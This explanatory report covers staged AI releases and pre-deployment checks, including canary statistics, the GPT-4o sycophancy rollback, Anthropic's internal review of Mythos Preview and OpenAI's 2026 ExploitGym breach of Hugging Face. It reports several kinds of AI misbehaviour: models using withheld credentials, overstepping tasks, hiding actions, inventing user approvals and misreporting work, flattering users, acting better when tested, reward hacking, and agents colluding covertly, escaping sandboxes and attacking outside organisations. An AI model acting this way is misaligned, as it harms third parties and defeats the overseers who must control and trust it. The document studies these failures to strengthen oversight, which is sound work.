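In a canary release, the new version acts for ordinary users for the first time. *Building Customer Support AI Agents at 100M-User Scale* (Gupta, Pacheco and colleagues, 2026) describes how Nubank, a financial company with more than 100 million users, starts new versions of its AI support agents on 1 to 5 percent of traffic. The company watches customer satisfaction, errors, the share of conversations the agent passes to staff and the share of problems customers solve without staff.

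Lonkar suggests limiting the agent's tools, data, number of actions and spending, as well as its traffic. The canary needs a written condition for stopping and a person with the authority to stop it. The agent must not change itself during the canary, because the team would then be watching a version it had never tested.

Simple arithmetic shows how long a canary should last. If a system does something harmful in a fraction *p* of its tasks, the chance that it gets through *n* tasks without harm is (1 − p)ⁿ, so the chance of at least one harmful act is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. The chance of a harmful act reaches 95 percent when *n* is about 3/p, which is the source of the divide-by-three rule for California's test miles.

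The agent from the earlier example does something harmful once in 10,000 tasks, or 100 times a day at a full release of one million tasks a day. In a 1 percent canary, it handles 10,000 tasks a day and causes one harmful act a day on average. The chance of seeing at least one is 63 percent after one day and 95 percent after three days, or 30,000 tasks.

A full release would get through 30,000 tasks in about 43 minutes, and in both cases the team should expect about three harmful acts in those 30,000 tasks. The canary helps by limiting the damage between the first harmful act and the moment someone stops the system. If noticing and stopping take two days, the canary causes about two more harmful acts in that time, compared with about 200 for the full release.

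A clean canary doesn't prove that the system is safe. Three days without a harmful act give 95 percent confidence only that the rate is below one in 10,000, which could still mean almost 100 harmful acts a day at full release. An intermediate step reduces this risk:

| Share of traffic | Tasks in three days | Harm rate that a clean result rules out | Most harmful acts a day still plausible at the next step |
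|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 or more | 10, at 10% of traffic |
| 10% | 300,000 | 1 in 100,000 or more | 10, at full release |
| 100% | 3,000,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 or more | 1, if full release continues |

By staying at 10 percent for three extra days, the team cuts the plausible harm on the first day of full release from 100 acts to ten.

These figures hold only if the team decides in advance when to look at the results. A team that checks every hour and expands the release the first time the numbers look good will often expand too early. Testing many versions creates a similar problem. If each bad version has a 5 percent chance of passing, the chance that at least one of 20 bad versions passes is 64 percent. Lonkar divides a total error allowance among all the versions and gives each later one a smaller share, so each new version needs stronger evidence than the last. If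 the total is 5 percent and there is only one test, the first version gets about 3 percent and the second less than 0.8 percent.

### Faults that a canary misses

The calculation depends on three assumptions that often fail: every task carries the same independent chance of harm, the canary resembles full release, and someone recognises a harmful act when it happens.

A fault that appears only after ten hours of work will not show up in ten-minute tasks, however many the agent completes. A canary can also miss faults that occur only in rare settings. Suppose the agent fails only with an accounting program that one customer in 500 uses. A canary with 100 customers has just an 18 percent chance of including anyone who uses it, even if each customer gives the agent a thousand tasks. For this reason, Lonkar warns against treating several tasks from one user as independent evidence. In such cases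 the team should count customers instead of tasks.

Other faults appear only at scale. A thousand agents may overload a database that ten could share without trouble, and they can also overload the people supervising them. If agents pass 2 percent of their tasks to staff, staff receive 200 cases a day during the canary in the example and 20,000 a day after the full release.

Waiting longer at 1 percent does little to reveal these faults. The team has to look for them deliberately, by running long tasks, choosing canary customers with unusual set-ups and testing the system under heavy artificial load.

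A larger sample also doesn't help when the measurement itself is wrong. In one of Lonkar's simulations, an automatic grader scored new versions much too high. A decision rule that relied on the grader approved at least one harmful version in 2,997 of 3,000 trials, and it did as badly with 80,000 cases per version as with 5,000. Checking the grader against a more reliable one on separate cases prevented every harmful approval, but with only 5,000 cases, the stricter rule also failed to approve between a quarter and a half of the good versions.

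### Widening the release and handing it over

At each increase, the team needs to know which failures will reverse the step automatically. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026) suggests triggers such as alerts about leaked data or an abnormal pattern of tool use. Under Statement 36, agencies should automate rollback for predefined critical failures and have a person assess the others. *Governed Capability Evolution* also allows a team to return a version to the sandbox or shadow mode, or restrict it to lower-risk settings, instead of removing it.

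In Kang's staged launch, the bank starts with code for internal tools, then moves to code that affects customers and finally to regulated functions such as credit approval. A type of task can move to lighter oversight only after at least 20 consecutive clean deployments, with no anomalies, few rejections by reviewers and approval from compliance staff. A single anomaly moves it back immediately. Loosening oversight more slowly than tightening it is sensible, but 20 is a small number. A process that fails one time in seven still has about a 5 percent chance of producing 20 clean deployments in a row.

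Reviewers' time also limits how fast a release can grow. Mohsenzadegan and colleagues recommend tracking how long cases wait and how many turn out not to need review, since overloaded reviewers may start approving cases mechanically. In a test of 150 constructed cases, their own checker never allowed an action that the human judges would have stopped, but it sent 30 of the 80 harmless cases to review. Singapore IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* states that continuous human oversight of all agent workflows "becomes impractical at scale".

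The launch ends when the team that ran it hands the system to the people who will operate it. The Digital Transformation Agency's *Statement 37* recommends that agencies define what triggers an alert, how serious it is and who receives it. *Statement 38* requires them to keep testing the system periodically and ensure that operators understand when, why and how to intervene.

After launch, a supplier's automatic updates can put a new version of the model into use without passing it through any of the stages, so Statement 35 tells agencies to find out whether they can disable such updates. Even when each update is compared with the version before it, small losses can add up. If each version may score two points lower than the last, ten updates can pass every comparison and still lower the score by 20 points. Lonkar avoids this by comparing every version with a fixed reference version, and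 by adding up the permitted losses whenever the team replaces the reference.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model in its ChatGPT service, in April 2025 and withdrew it within days. The update made the model sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the second of two post-mortems, explains how the update got through the company's checks.

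The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial. One was a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

OpenAI's offline tests of the update, including tests of behaviour, generally looked good. It then ran an A/B test, which compares results from groups of users given different versions. The small number of users who tried the update seemed to like it. The safety tests that could block a launch mostly covered harm by malicious users, and none of the launch tests tracked sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model "felt" slightly off, but they did not identify the problem as sycophancy, and some were more concerned about the model's tone and style.

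OpenAI therefore had to decide whether a few people's impressions were enough reason to hold back an update with good results. It launched the update, relying on the positive signals from users, and later called this "the wrong call". Neither post-mortem names the person who decided.

The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. OpenAI watched early usage and feedback, and by Sunday it was clear that something was wrong. Late that night the company changed the system prompt (the standing instructions the model receives with every conversation), and this quickly reduced much of the harm. On Monday it began a full rollback, which took about 24 hours because OpenAI wanted to keep the service stable and avoid causing new problems.

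The A/B test was in effect a canary, and it failed because it measured users' approval, which the update had been trained partly to win. That approval was therefore poor evidence that the update was good, and a larger test would only have made OpenAI more confident in the wrong answer. The first post-mortem, OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, adds that the company had focused too much on short-term feedback and not enough on how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. It also says that ChatGPT had 500 million users a week. A 1 percent canary would reach about five million of them, so a large company should limit the number of people exposed as well as the percentage.

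After the rollback, OpenAI said it would treat deception, unreliability and personality problems as reasons to block a launch, even when A/B tests looked good. It was adding tests for sycophancy, and it planned to give expert testers' impressions more weight and let volunteers try some updates early. The company had not announced the update because it expected the effect to be subtle, and it promised to announce even small updates.

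### Is staging too slow?

Critics can object that a staged launch is too slow for companies under competitive pressure. The three steps in the table take nine days, so a company that updates its system every week would never finish them before the next update. A rival that releases immediately gains users and learns from them sooner. Waiting can also be more dangerous than releasing, for instance when the new version fixes a security hole. Small companies face a different difficulty, because they handle fewer tasks. An agent with 1,000 tasks a day would need 30 days at full release to reach 30,000 tasks, and more than eight years at 1 percent.

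Nubank's experience suggests that staging and fast improvement can go together. After discarding unpromising versions in offline tests, the company tried ten versions of its agent for questions about card deliveries, starting each at 1 percent of traffic. Customer satisfaction rose by 37 percentage points over earlier versions, and the share of customers who solved their problem without staff rose by 29 points. Gupta and colleagues do not report how much time the staging added, or whether a canary ever caught a harmful fault. Their main online measures were satisfaction and self-service, and satisfaction is the kind of signal that misled OpenAI.

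Lonkar proposes that the team classify each change by risk before testing it, so that a new phrase in the agent's replies gets a shorter canary than new access to payments. Kang estimates, from assumed inputs, that oversight graded by risk would preserve 84 to 97 percent of the speed of ungoverned AI coding. The central figure of 91 percent, for example, assumes that 70 percent of tasks are low-risk and run at 98 percent of full speed. A small company with too few tasks for the statistics can instead have a person approve every irreversible action, which is feasible when such actions are few.

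These replies show that staging can be less of a burden than critics fear, but they don't remove the competitive pressure. A company bears most of the losses from delaying its launch, while users and outsiders bear much of the harm from a bad one. The company therefore has an incentive to wait less than it should, especially if its rivals don't wait at all. A rule that applied to all of them would weaken that incentive, but Australia's standard covers government agencies, not the companies competing to release new models.

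## How do AI companies check a new model before their own staff use it?

Until February 2026, Anthropic had no separate check between training a model and letting its own staff use it. Staff could use a snapshot of the model in coding agents as soon as it seemed ready based on tests run during training. Some of these agents worked in "auto mode", in which software, instead of the user, approves or blocks many of the agent's actions.

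Anthropic added a check for Claude Mythos Preview because early signs in training suggested that the model would be unusually capable. According to the model's system card, the company wanted to reduce the risk of a misaligned model (one whose behaviour conflicts with its makers' intentions) acting against Anthropic from inside the company's own systems.

### The 24-hour check

For 24 hours, Anthropic kept the model out of agentic tools such as Claude Code, its coding agent, and let only a small group test it. Specialists in alignment (making models behave as intended), interpretability (studying what happens inside a model) and security ran roughly a dozen assessments at the same time. They included:

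- an automated behavioural audit, in which one AI model puts the new model into invented situations and another scores what it does
- the same audit on an altered version of the model, in which researchers had suppressed the internal signals associated with being tested
- tests of the model's ability to evade safeguards
- checks for *sandbagging*, which means deliberately doing badly on tests of dangerous abilities
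- measurements of how much the model can work out in its head, without writing down any reasoning that a monitor could read
- a replay of a week of real prompts from Anthropic's internal coding agents, with monitoring software reading the responses
- a review of the model's recent behaviour in reinforcement learning
- attempts by security specialists to make the model steal its own weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) or the company's most important cryptographic keys

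The behavioural audit covers the widest range of situations. When Anthropic later ran it on the finished model, the investigating model conducted 2,300 sessions based on about 1,150 scenario descriptions, most of them written by people. The investigator can pose as a user, make up tools and their results, and restart a conversation to try a different approach. It can run far more sessions in a day than human testers could, but the audit can only find behaviour that its scenarios provoke.

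The team found no evidence that the model had coherent misaligned goals and recommended letting staff use it in agents. Anthropic's research leadership reviewed the recommendation before allowing this. Even under pressure, the model refused to help steal its weights or the keys. In one test, its system prompt contained malicious instructions, and it told the user about them instead of obeying.

Less reassuringly, the team found that the model was better than its predecessor at completing a hidden side task without a monitor flagging it. It could also do more reasoning without writing it down, which made it more plausible that it could make plans that never appeared in its written reasoning. It sometimes claimed to have completed steps it had skipped, or submitted mathematical proofs it knew were wrong. The team judged that such behaviour was still detectable, though the model's skill made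 it harder to spot.

Anthropic's staff began using the model on 24 February 2026. In its account of the check, the company doesn't mention any result that would have required a delay, whereas start-up procedures for reactors specify such results.

### What the check missed

The worst behaviour appeared only after staff had started using the model. Anthropic observed a few dozen significant incidents during internal use, nearly all of them with earlier versions. Typically, the model got past an obstacle in a difficult task by means it should have known were off limits. For example, it obtained credentials that Anthropic had deliberately withheld, and it put internal material on a public website. When a researcher asked it to end one evaluation, it also shut down everyone else's similar evaluations. In a few cases, it tried to hide what it had done. After investigating, Anthropic was fairly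 confident that the model had been trying to finish its assigned tasks, not pursuing a hidden goal.

Anthropic gives several reasons why the check missed this, besides the difficulty of imitating long working sessions. The worst behaviour is rare, so the team would have needed many sessions to see it. Limiting access to a small group also reduced the variety of work the model did. The 24-hour deadline encouraged the team to look for the most blatant failures. Anthropic later concluded that it should also have tried the tests on an earlier snapshot of the model to find faults in the tests.

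Anthropic has since published figures that show how rare the behaviour was. Software later scans records of most staff use and flags the most worrying sessions. According to Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), researchers then read about 50 of these sessions a week. The system card gives most rates per *completion*, which is a single output from the model, and a long session contains many completions. The last column uses the divide-by-three rule from the discussion of canary releases.

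| Behaviour in internal use | Share of completions | Completions needed for a 95% chance of seeing it once |
|---|---|---|
| Working around a restriction to finish a task | Below 1 in 10,000 | More than 30,000 |
| Starting another agent with looser permissions than the user probably intended | Below 1 in 10,000 | More than 30,000 |
| Clear dishonesty | Below 1 in 500,000 | More than 1.5 million |
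| Moving data without authorisation | Below 1 in 500,000 | More than 1.5 million |

A small group running many agents might produce 30,000 completions in a day, but probably not 1.5 million. Replaying old prompts easily adds volume but, like shadow mode, can't show how a long task would have gone if the new model had run it by itself.

These figures make the check look more hopeless than it was, because testers can set up situations that provoke bad behaviour instead of waiting for it to occur naturally. A behaviour that appears once in a million ordinary outputs may appear in one in ten tests designed to elicit it. But testers need some idea of which behaviour to provoke.

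Anthropic reviewed several hundred thousand training transcripts and found that the model tried to get around network restrictions in about 0.05 percent of episodes and succeeded in about 0.01 percent. It did so to download data that would let it skip the assigned work. More generally, it gained access it wasn't supposed to have in about 0.2 percent of episodes. The model later behaved similarly on the company's own systems. Anthropic had seen similar signs before the launch and was somewhat concerned, but did not know whether the behaviour would carry over to real use.

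In another case, the company did act on a warning from training. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that in February it discarded three days of reinforcement learning on Mythos Preview. The model had started writing notes to "the reviewer" in its code, even in tasks that never mentioned one, and adding disclaimer after disclaimer to win a reward meant for honesty. Anthropic changed the training tasks and went back to a snapshot from before the model learned these habits. Nobody was relying on the model for work yet, so the company lost only the three days.

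Even a longer assessment can miss a fault that depends on unusual conditions. Anthropic tests its auditing methods on models that researchers have trained to misbehave. In an exercise described in its risk update for Mythos Preview, the audit missed one of these models. The model misbehaved under conditions that Anthropic considered plausible in real use but that did not occur in its internal use at the time. The company's monitoring software detected the harmful behaviour when it occurred. The audits had succeeded in all earlier exercises of this kind, so one failure doesn't make them useless, but it suggests that passing an audit is a poor reason to turn off monitoring.

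Anthropic still considers the 24-hour check worthwhile and said it would repeat it for future models. That seems right, since a day is a short delay for a chance to catch a model that openly tries to steal its own weights. The bigger weakness was that once the model had passed, staff used it widely, often with more access and less supervision than earlier models. Like the safety review at a chemical plant, the check was a single hold point with no further stages. Anthropic could have given the model to a few teams first, on systems where mistakes were easy to reverse. This would have produced the long sessions that the check lacked while exposing less of the company to risk.

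Anthropic instead relied on noticing and responding to problems. When staff discover strange behaviour, they report it on the company's internal messaging system and decide how thoroughly to investigate it. They may undo the damage, search for similar cases, block the behaviour or change how they train the model. Anthropic adjusted the training several times in response to the incidents, and it says the final version is greatly improved. But in its risk update, it acknowledged that it had not evaluated how well such investigations would catch a misaligned model.

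### Evaluation awareness

A longer check would not solve the problem of *evaluation awareness*, a model's recognition or suspicion that it is being tested. A model that suspects a test may behave better than it would at work, as a restaurant might on the day of an inspection. The company then couldn't rely on good results to predict how the model would behave with access to internal systems when it doesn't think anyone is checking.

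Models sometimes write in their reasoning that they may be in a test, but they can also suspect this without writing it down, so Anthropic examined Mythos Preview's internal activity. Anthropic found signs that the model was privately considering that it might be in a test in about 29 percent of transcripts from the main behavioural test suite. Anthropic had not used this method on earlier models, so the figure doesn't show whether the problem is growing.

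Anthropic considers 29 percent low enough, together with its other evidence, to give it a reasonably comprehensive picture of how the model behaves in unusual situations. This is somewhat reasonable, because the model's behaviour should be closer to normal in the 71 percent of transcripts where it showed no sign of suspicion. But that depends on the method detecting most of the suspicion that exists. And if the model was most suspicious in the most dramatic scenarios, such as an easy opportunity to steal its own weights, the tests would be least informative about the most dangerous behaviour.

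Researchers can also test whether a model's suspicion that it is being tested affects its behaviour. They identify a pattern of internal activity associated with being tested, suppress it while the model is working, and see whether the behaviour gets worse. The 24-hour check used an altered version of the model for this purpose. When Anthropic did the same with Claude Mythos 5, released in June 2026, the model's behaviour did not change dramatically. The company concluded that evaluation awareness was probably not hiding extreme misbehaviour in the kinds of situations it tests. It also found that different ways of measuring evaluation awareness gave inconsistent results, and that Mythos 5 could identify many evaluations when asked to.

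There is direct evidence that a model can behave better because it recognises a test. The blogger thezvi (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, describes an experiment from the risk report that Anthropic published in August 2026. Anthropic trained an early snapshot of Claude Opus 4.8 to become a habitual reward hacker. On a set of impossible coding tasks, the trained model cheated significantly less when the researchers presented the tasks as a test for reward hacking. It often wrote in its reasoning that it was choosing not to cheat because the test called for that. Presenting the tasks this way made no significant difference to the snapshot's behaviour before the extra training.

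Anthropic created that model deliberately, so the experiment doesn't show that its ordinary models do the same. But it supports thezvi's argument that evaluation awareness undermines tests much more if the model is dangerously misaligned. Such a model has a reason to change its behavior when it suspects a test, whereas a harmless model can carry on as usual. Reassuring results from harmless models are therefore little evidence of how well the tests would work on a dangerous one.

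One remedy is to make tests look more like real work. Anthropic now runs some of its audits in real sandboxes with copies of its own code, and Mythos 5 apparently had difficulty distinguishing these audits from actual use. The most realistic test is to monitor the model closely during actual use, but by then it can cause real damage.

### The dispute over the February Risk Report

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its own rules for managing severe risks, requires the company to publish regular Risk Reports. These must cover all its public models and any staff-only model that Anthropic determines could pose significant risks beyond those of the public models. Staff began using Mythos Preview on 24 February, the day Anthropic updated the policy and apparently also published its February *Risk Report* (2026). The most capable model in that report was Claude Opus 4.6, and one critic asked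 whether the report should also have included Mythos Preview.

Anthropic was worried enough about Mythos Preview to delay its internal use for a special check, which it had never done before. The check found that the model was better than its predecessor at avoiding detection. By April, Anthropic believed that Mythos Preview probably posed the greatest alignment-related risk of any model it had released.

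In Anthropic's defence, the policy depends on what the company determines, and in February it had just completed a review that recommended going ahead. It later wrote that it had not known how risky the early versions were. The reporting cut-off may also have been a practical reason. According to thezvi, Risk Reports cover events up to about a month before publication, and the August report's cut-off was 15 July. A similar cut-off in February would have excluded a model that staff had not yet started using.

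Either argument might satisfy the policy's wording, but neither helps an outsider who relied on the report to learn what was running inside the company. Anthropic published its analysis of Mythos Preview on 7 April, six weeks after internal use began. It rated the overall risk as "very low, but higher than for previous models". It also disclosed errors in its training, monitoring, evaluation and security processes, and said this standard of rigour would be insufficient for more capable models. In August, as thezvi points out, Anthropic raised its rating of the February risk from "very low" to "low".

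The August report does cover two models that only staff use. Anthropic has also said it is setting up a regular process for publishing findings about its models' behaviour that don't appear in system cards, with criteria for what it reports and when. This could shorten the wait for outsiders, depending on how soon the criteria require the company to report.

### Checks on later models

Anthropic's staff made substantial use of early snapshots of the model behind Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 before its June release. According to the system card, Anthropic found that the model worked around restrictions during this period in fewer than 1 in 10,000 monitored completions, about as often as Mythos Preview had. It sometimes read instructions as permitting more than they did, and in one case it invented a user message approving a change to an experiment and then made the change. This is a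 particular problem for a company that relies on human approval, because the approval has to come from somewhere the model can't write to.

The fullest description of a later check concerns a model that Anthropic doesn't plan to sell, which the August risk report calls Model 2. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) quotes the company as saying that it routinely trains and evaluates exploratory versions it does not intend to release. According to thezvi, Model 2 is somewhat more capable than Mythos 5. On a test of finding the causes of difficult problems from Anthropic's own past work, it succeeded 62.8 percent of the time, compared with 50.3 percent for Mythos 5. A model like this never goes through a review before public release, so the check before internal use is the main opportunity to stop it.

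Anthropic now conducts a formal review before deploying a model internally. It also limited Model 2 at first to parts of the company with better controls, an intermediate step that was missing in February.

The review has weaknesses. As thezvi describes it, it is short by necessity and consists mostly of discussions among the people most closely involved. Most or all of the evidence comes from older snapshots, because the newest version has only just come out of training. This conflicts with the principle that a team should freeze a version and then test it. thezvi suggests that the main review should perhaps come before widespread internal use, which may pose the greatest danger. But some of the most useful evidence comes from internal use. A limited deployment is a reasonable compromise, provided that the company reviews the results before giving the model to everyone else.

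In August 2026 Anthropic, like OpenAI, extended its monitoring of internal use. Anthropic's monitoring now covers most of the ways its staff use its most advanced models as agents. At the end of that month, the company reported that it was also building controls to stop employees from accidentally running agents with weaker protections.

### What the companies' written rules require

Anthropic's check began as a decision about one model and became a regular review within six months. The rules other large developers published in 2025 cover internal use in narrower circumstances.

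The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework applies to agents that only OpenAI's staff use if the agents are significant and represent a substantial increase in capability. An internal Safety Advisory Group reviews reports on what the system can do and how well the safeguards work, then makes a recommendation. The chief executive or a designee makes the final decision.

The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework extends the company's safety case reviews to large-scale internal deployments once a model reaches a set level of ability in AI research and development. Meta's February 2025 Frontier AI Framework focuses on cyberattacks and on chemical and biological weapons. If Meta assesses a model as high-risk in one of these areas, it limits access to a core research team. If the risk is critical, it stops development and lets only a small number of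 experts use the model.

Whether rules like these require a check depends on what triggers them. Mythos Preview did not cross Anthropic's threshold for automating AI research, yet it caused a few dozen significant incidents inside the company. A rule that applied only above a similar threshold might not have required any check before staff started using the model. Meta's categories would not obviously have covered the incidents either, since they arose from ordinary work and not from an attempt to build a weapon or attack somebody. OpenAI's wording comes closer because it covers any internal agent that represents a large jump in capability. Anthropic also cited such a jump as the reason for its 24-hour check.

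A simpler rule would require approval whenever staff intend to let a new version change shared code, use credentials or start other agents, regardless of its scores on tests of dangerous capabilities. Most of the incidents with Mythos Preview involved this kind of access. Unlike a capability threshold, the rule would also cover a less capable model that someone wanted to connect to an important system.

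## What went wrong in the AI companies' own tests in 2026?

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing left their restricted environment and entered other companies' systems, including those of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. No one had instructed them to do this. Within weeks, Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, found that agents in their own tests had also acted against real organisations. *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (Office of Rep. Lieu, 2026) reports that Meta disclosed a similar case and traced it to a mistake by an outside testing company.

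OpenAI's agents were taking a test called ExploitGym, which measures whether a model can find and exploit software weaknesses. OpenAI switched off some safeguards for the test because refusals would hide how well a model could attack. That left the sandbox to keep the agents away from real systems. Most of the activity came from an unreleased research model, used by only a few OpenAI staff, that the company had trained to be persistent and to work with other agents. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) counts about 1,200 agents that exchanged messages although OpenAI meant to keep them apart. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face.

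### The warnings before the breach

OpenAI's staff saw signs of trouble three times before the breach. The first time was in late May, when a team noticed that agents in that month's training runs had begun using an internal software service as a makeshift message board to leave notes for one another. The team also noticed cases in which agents reached the internet without permission.

On 27 June, a security tool raised an alert about unusual activity in the research network. Responders traced it to an ExploitGym run and recognised that the agents were using the service as a message board and as a way into other parts of the network. The on-call staff then advised that there was no need to stop the run.

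OpenAI's technical report doesn't explain that advice. *OpenAI Offers Straight Laced Postmortem*, an essay on the discussion site LessWrong, criticises the report for not including any employee's reasoning about any of the decisions. One possible explanation is that an alert about hacking looked like a sign that the test was working, because the test asks agents to break into software. The staff had noticed the problem and found its source, and they could have stopped it.

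The activity continued for another week and overloaded the service, which failed late on 4 July. After an alert the next day, responders discovered that the agents had taken administrator control of the service. The responders took it offline, cancelled the agents' credentials, rebuilt the service with tighter restrictions and reported the flaw to the software's maker. OpenAI resumed its cybersecurity evaluations on 7 July.

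According to OpenAI, the leaders handling this incident did not know about the message board or understand why communication between the agents mattered. Yet the responders of 27 June had identified it eight days earlier, and another team had seen it in May. The leaders treated the event as a software fault and fixed it. They don't seem to have asked why the agents had been looking for a way in, or whether they would look for another. At a nuclear plant, an unexpected result would have delayed the restart until designated people had explained it.

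By 8 July the agents had reached the internet again and set up a new message board. OpenAI notes that the agents responsible had been trained while the first message board existed. If so, not acting on the warning in May could have allowed continued training to strengthen the behaviour.

The agents broke into Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July, and Hugging Face announced the attack on 16 July. The next day OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. On 19 July an OpenAI security tool flagged agents' activity inside the company's network, and staff began stopping the ExploitGym runs. On 20 July staff found credentials that Hugging Face had already identified as stolen, and the two companies realised they were probably investigating the same incident. OpenAI disclosed its involvement on 21 July. Hugging Face had already contacted the FBI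 by the time OpenAI understood what had happened, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

OpenAI took several days to stop the research model everywhere. Staff reported on 23 July that they had shut down all work involving the model's family. Two days later, OpenAI halted all training and use of the model and its derivatives. On 29 July it found one more version still running and shut that down too. A practice shutdown before the evaluations might have shown that the company had no quick way to find every copy.

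### What was missing

These evaluations lacked the protections that OpenAI gives its customers. In its products, a system prompt instructs the model to stay within its task, classifiers (programs that sort requests into safe and dangerous) block some requests, and in its coding tool a second model can review risky actions before they take effect. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that with the usual ChatGPT software and system prompt, the models' tendency to attack infrastructure during ExploitGym could fall more than a hundredfold. The second model would also have flagged many of the dangerous actions.

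The test required turning off classifiers that block hacking, but a program that only monitors the agents and alerts someone need not affect the score. OpenAI already ran chain-of-thought monitoring on many of its most advanced training runs and on most of its staff's use of coding agents, but not on these evaluations.

The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* reports that Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, said the model went unmonitored because the company had underestimated what it could do. An estimate of a model's abilities is a poor basis for choosing an evaluation's safeguards, because the evaluation is meant to find out what the model can do. If the estimate is too low, the model will be tested with weaker safeguards than it needs.

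OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring would have paged the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. But it had expanded that monitoring since the incident and, for its wider review of past training, had tuned its monitors to recognise the kinds of behaviour involved. Monitors are likely to do better on a case their makers have studied than on a new one.

Even if the estimate is right, paging someone would have helped only if that person had stopped the agents, and nobody stopped them after the alert of 27 June.

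The early signs also involved more than one team's area of work. OpenAI says that agents' behaviour does not always fit its categories for safety or security incidents, and that recognising it can take expertise from several teams. The company published two accounts on the same day, and they differ slightly in how they describe the delay. The technical report says some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response", while the shorter account says they "should have".

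The test itself made matters worse because its 898 ExploitGym tasks included 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, some of which may have been impossible. These 198 tasks made up 22 percent of the test but 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. The agents rarely gave up, and the longer they worked on a task, the more likely they were to start probing the sandbox and find the message board.

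An experiment at Anthropic suggests that faulty tasks in training can have a similar effect. Researchers deliberately trained a model on 80 sets of tasks that it could cheat on. In simulations, the model then broke out of its sandbox and attacked simulated outside companies. Neither the same model before this training nor several of Anthropic's released models misbehaved as much. Anthropic had already found many faulty tasks in its real training. In April it froze all changes to its training tasks for about a month, and it flagged more than 10 percent of the task sets for problems such as cheating or broken tasks.

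### OpenAI's reforms and their first test

OpenAI let the run continue on 27 June because nobody thought it necessary to stop. It has since reversed that default, and now pauses a run unless staff can show within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false. Pages now go out at any hour, and staff may end the experiment outright.

OpenAI aims to send the alert within 30 minutes after its monitoring system detects the behaviour, so even if everyone follows the rule, an hour could pass before the pause, which leaves time for damage. The company is working on a way to end evaluations automatically when nobody answers a page, and it eventually wants severe cases to trigger a shutdown without waiting for a person.

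The first known test came on 20 September. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that an agent in training reached a public chatbot although OpenAI had meant to keep it offline. The monitoring system alerted staff after 15 minutes, and they stopped the training run about two and a half hours later. The alert came much faster than in July, when the agents were active for 11 days after regaining internet access before the system raised an alert. But stopping the run took about five times as long as the 30-minute rule allows. The rule covers only the most severe alerts, so the delay may not have broken it. If it didn't, OpenAI's definition of a severe alert may be too narrow, since the agent had escaped the limits on its internet access.

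OpenAI also promised to define who may make the important decisions in such an incident, including pausing or ending the activity, isolating systems, notifying affected outsiders and approving a restart. The right to approve a restart deserves as much attention as the right to stop. On 7 July, OpenAI restarted its evaluations before its leaders understood what the agents had been doing. If a named person had needed to approve that restart, the company would at least have had a point at which to stop and ask. In August, OpenAI published the list of decisions but not who may make each one.

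Immediately after the incident, OpenAI paused its most advanced models wherever they could run code or use tools with internet access in its research systems, then decided case by case what could resume. It also stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. Fortune reports that this was the first time the company had paused parts of its AI development over safety concerns.

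The Hugging Face breach was only one reason for the pause. On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out "critical" cyber capabilities in Astra, a model that was not involved in the attack. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework committed it to pausing development at that level. The pause therefore doesn't show what OpenAI would have done after the breach alone.

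OpenAI also held back its largest planned reinforcement learning run while it trained and evaluated models on a smaller scale. This applies a staged launch to training, which makes sense because the agents had first learned to misuse the internal service during training. But a small run may not reveal behaviour that appears only after more training. In one of the training runs that produced the research model, serious cases of unauthorised communication became more common as training went on.

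The largest run was still on hold on 26 August. After the September incident, OpenAI paused training, evaluations and tool use for its most powerful models until it had added further precautions. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Shelves Next-Gen ‘GPT-6.1 Astra’ Over Safety Failures* reported on 29 September that training of the most advanced models was still paused.

By then OpenAI had released a first Astra model, but it dropped its plan to release the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, in October. In tests, GPT-6.1 Astra sometimes continued with a project without asking permission or gave false accounts of what it had done. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it "didn't quite meet the bar". Anthropic launched a competing model the same day. OpenAI's decision to drop the plan is better evidence of a change in practice than the promises made in August, because a go/no-go decision has little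 value if the answer is always yes.

On 18 August, OpenAI promised to revise its Preparedness Framework, with help from outside organisations, so that one set of rules covers both training and release. It gave no date for the revised version and does not appear to have published one by early December. The Next Web points out that OpenAI dissolved its preparedness team in July.

OpenAI delivered the incident-reporting system it had promised. It published *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* on 16 September, along with reports on six cases. Any employee can flag a case and ask the company to publish it, according to ITPro's *OpenAI reveals six more rogue AI incidents*. Safety and alignment teams investigate, and technical staff decide whether to disclose the case. The Korea Times' *OpenAI plans regular reports on unexpected AI behavior* (2026) adds that complex cases, especially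 those affecting outsiders, go to a "Large Investigation" track, which would have included the Hugging Face case.

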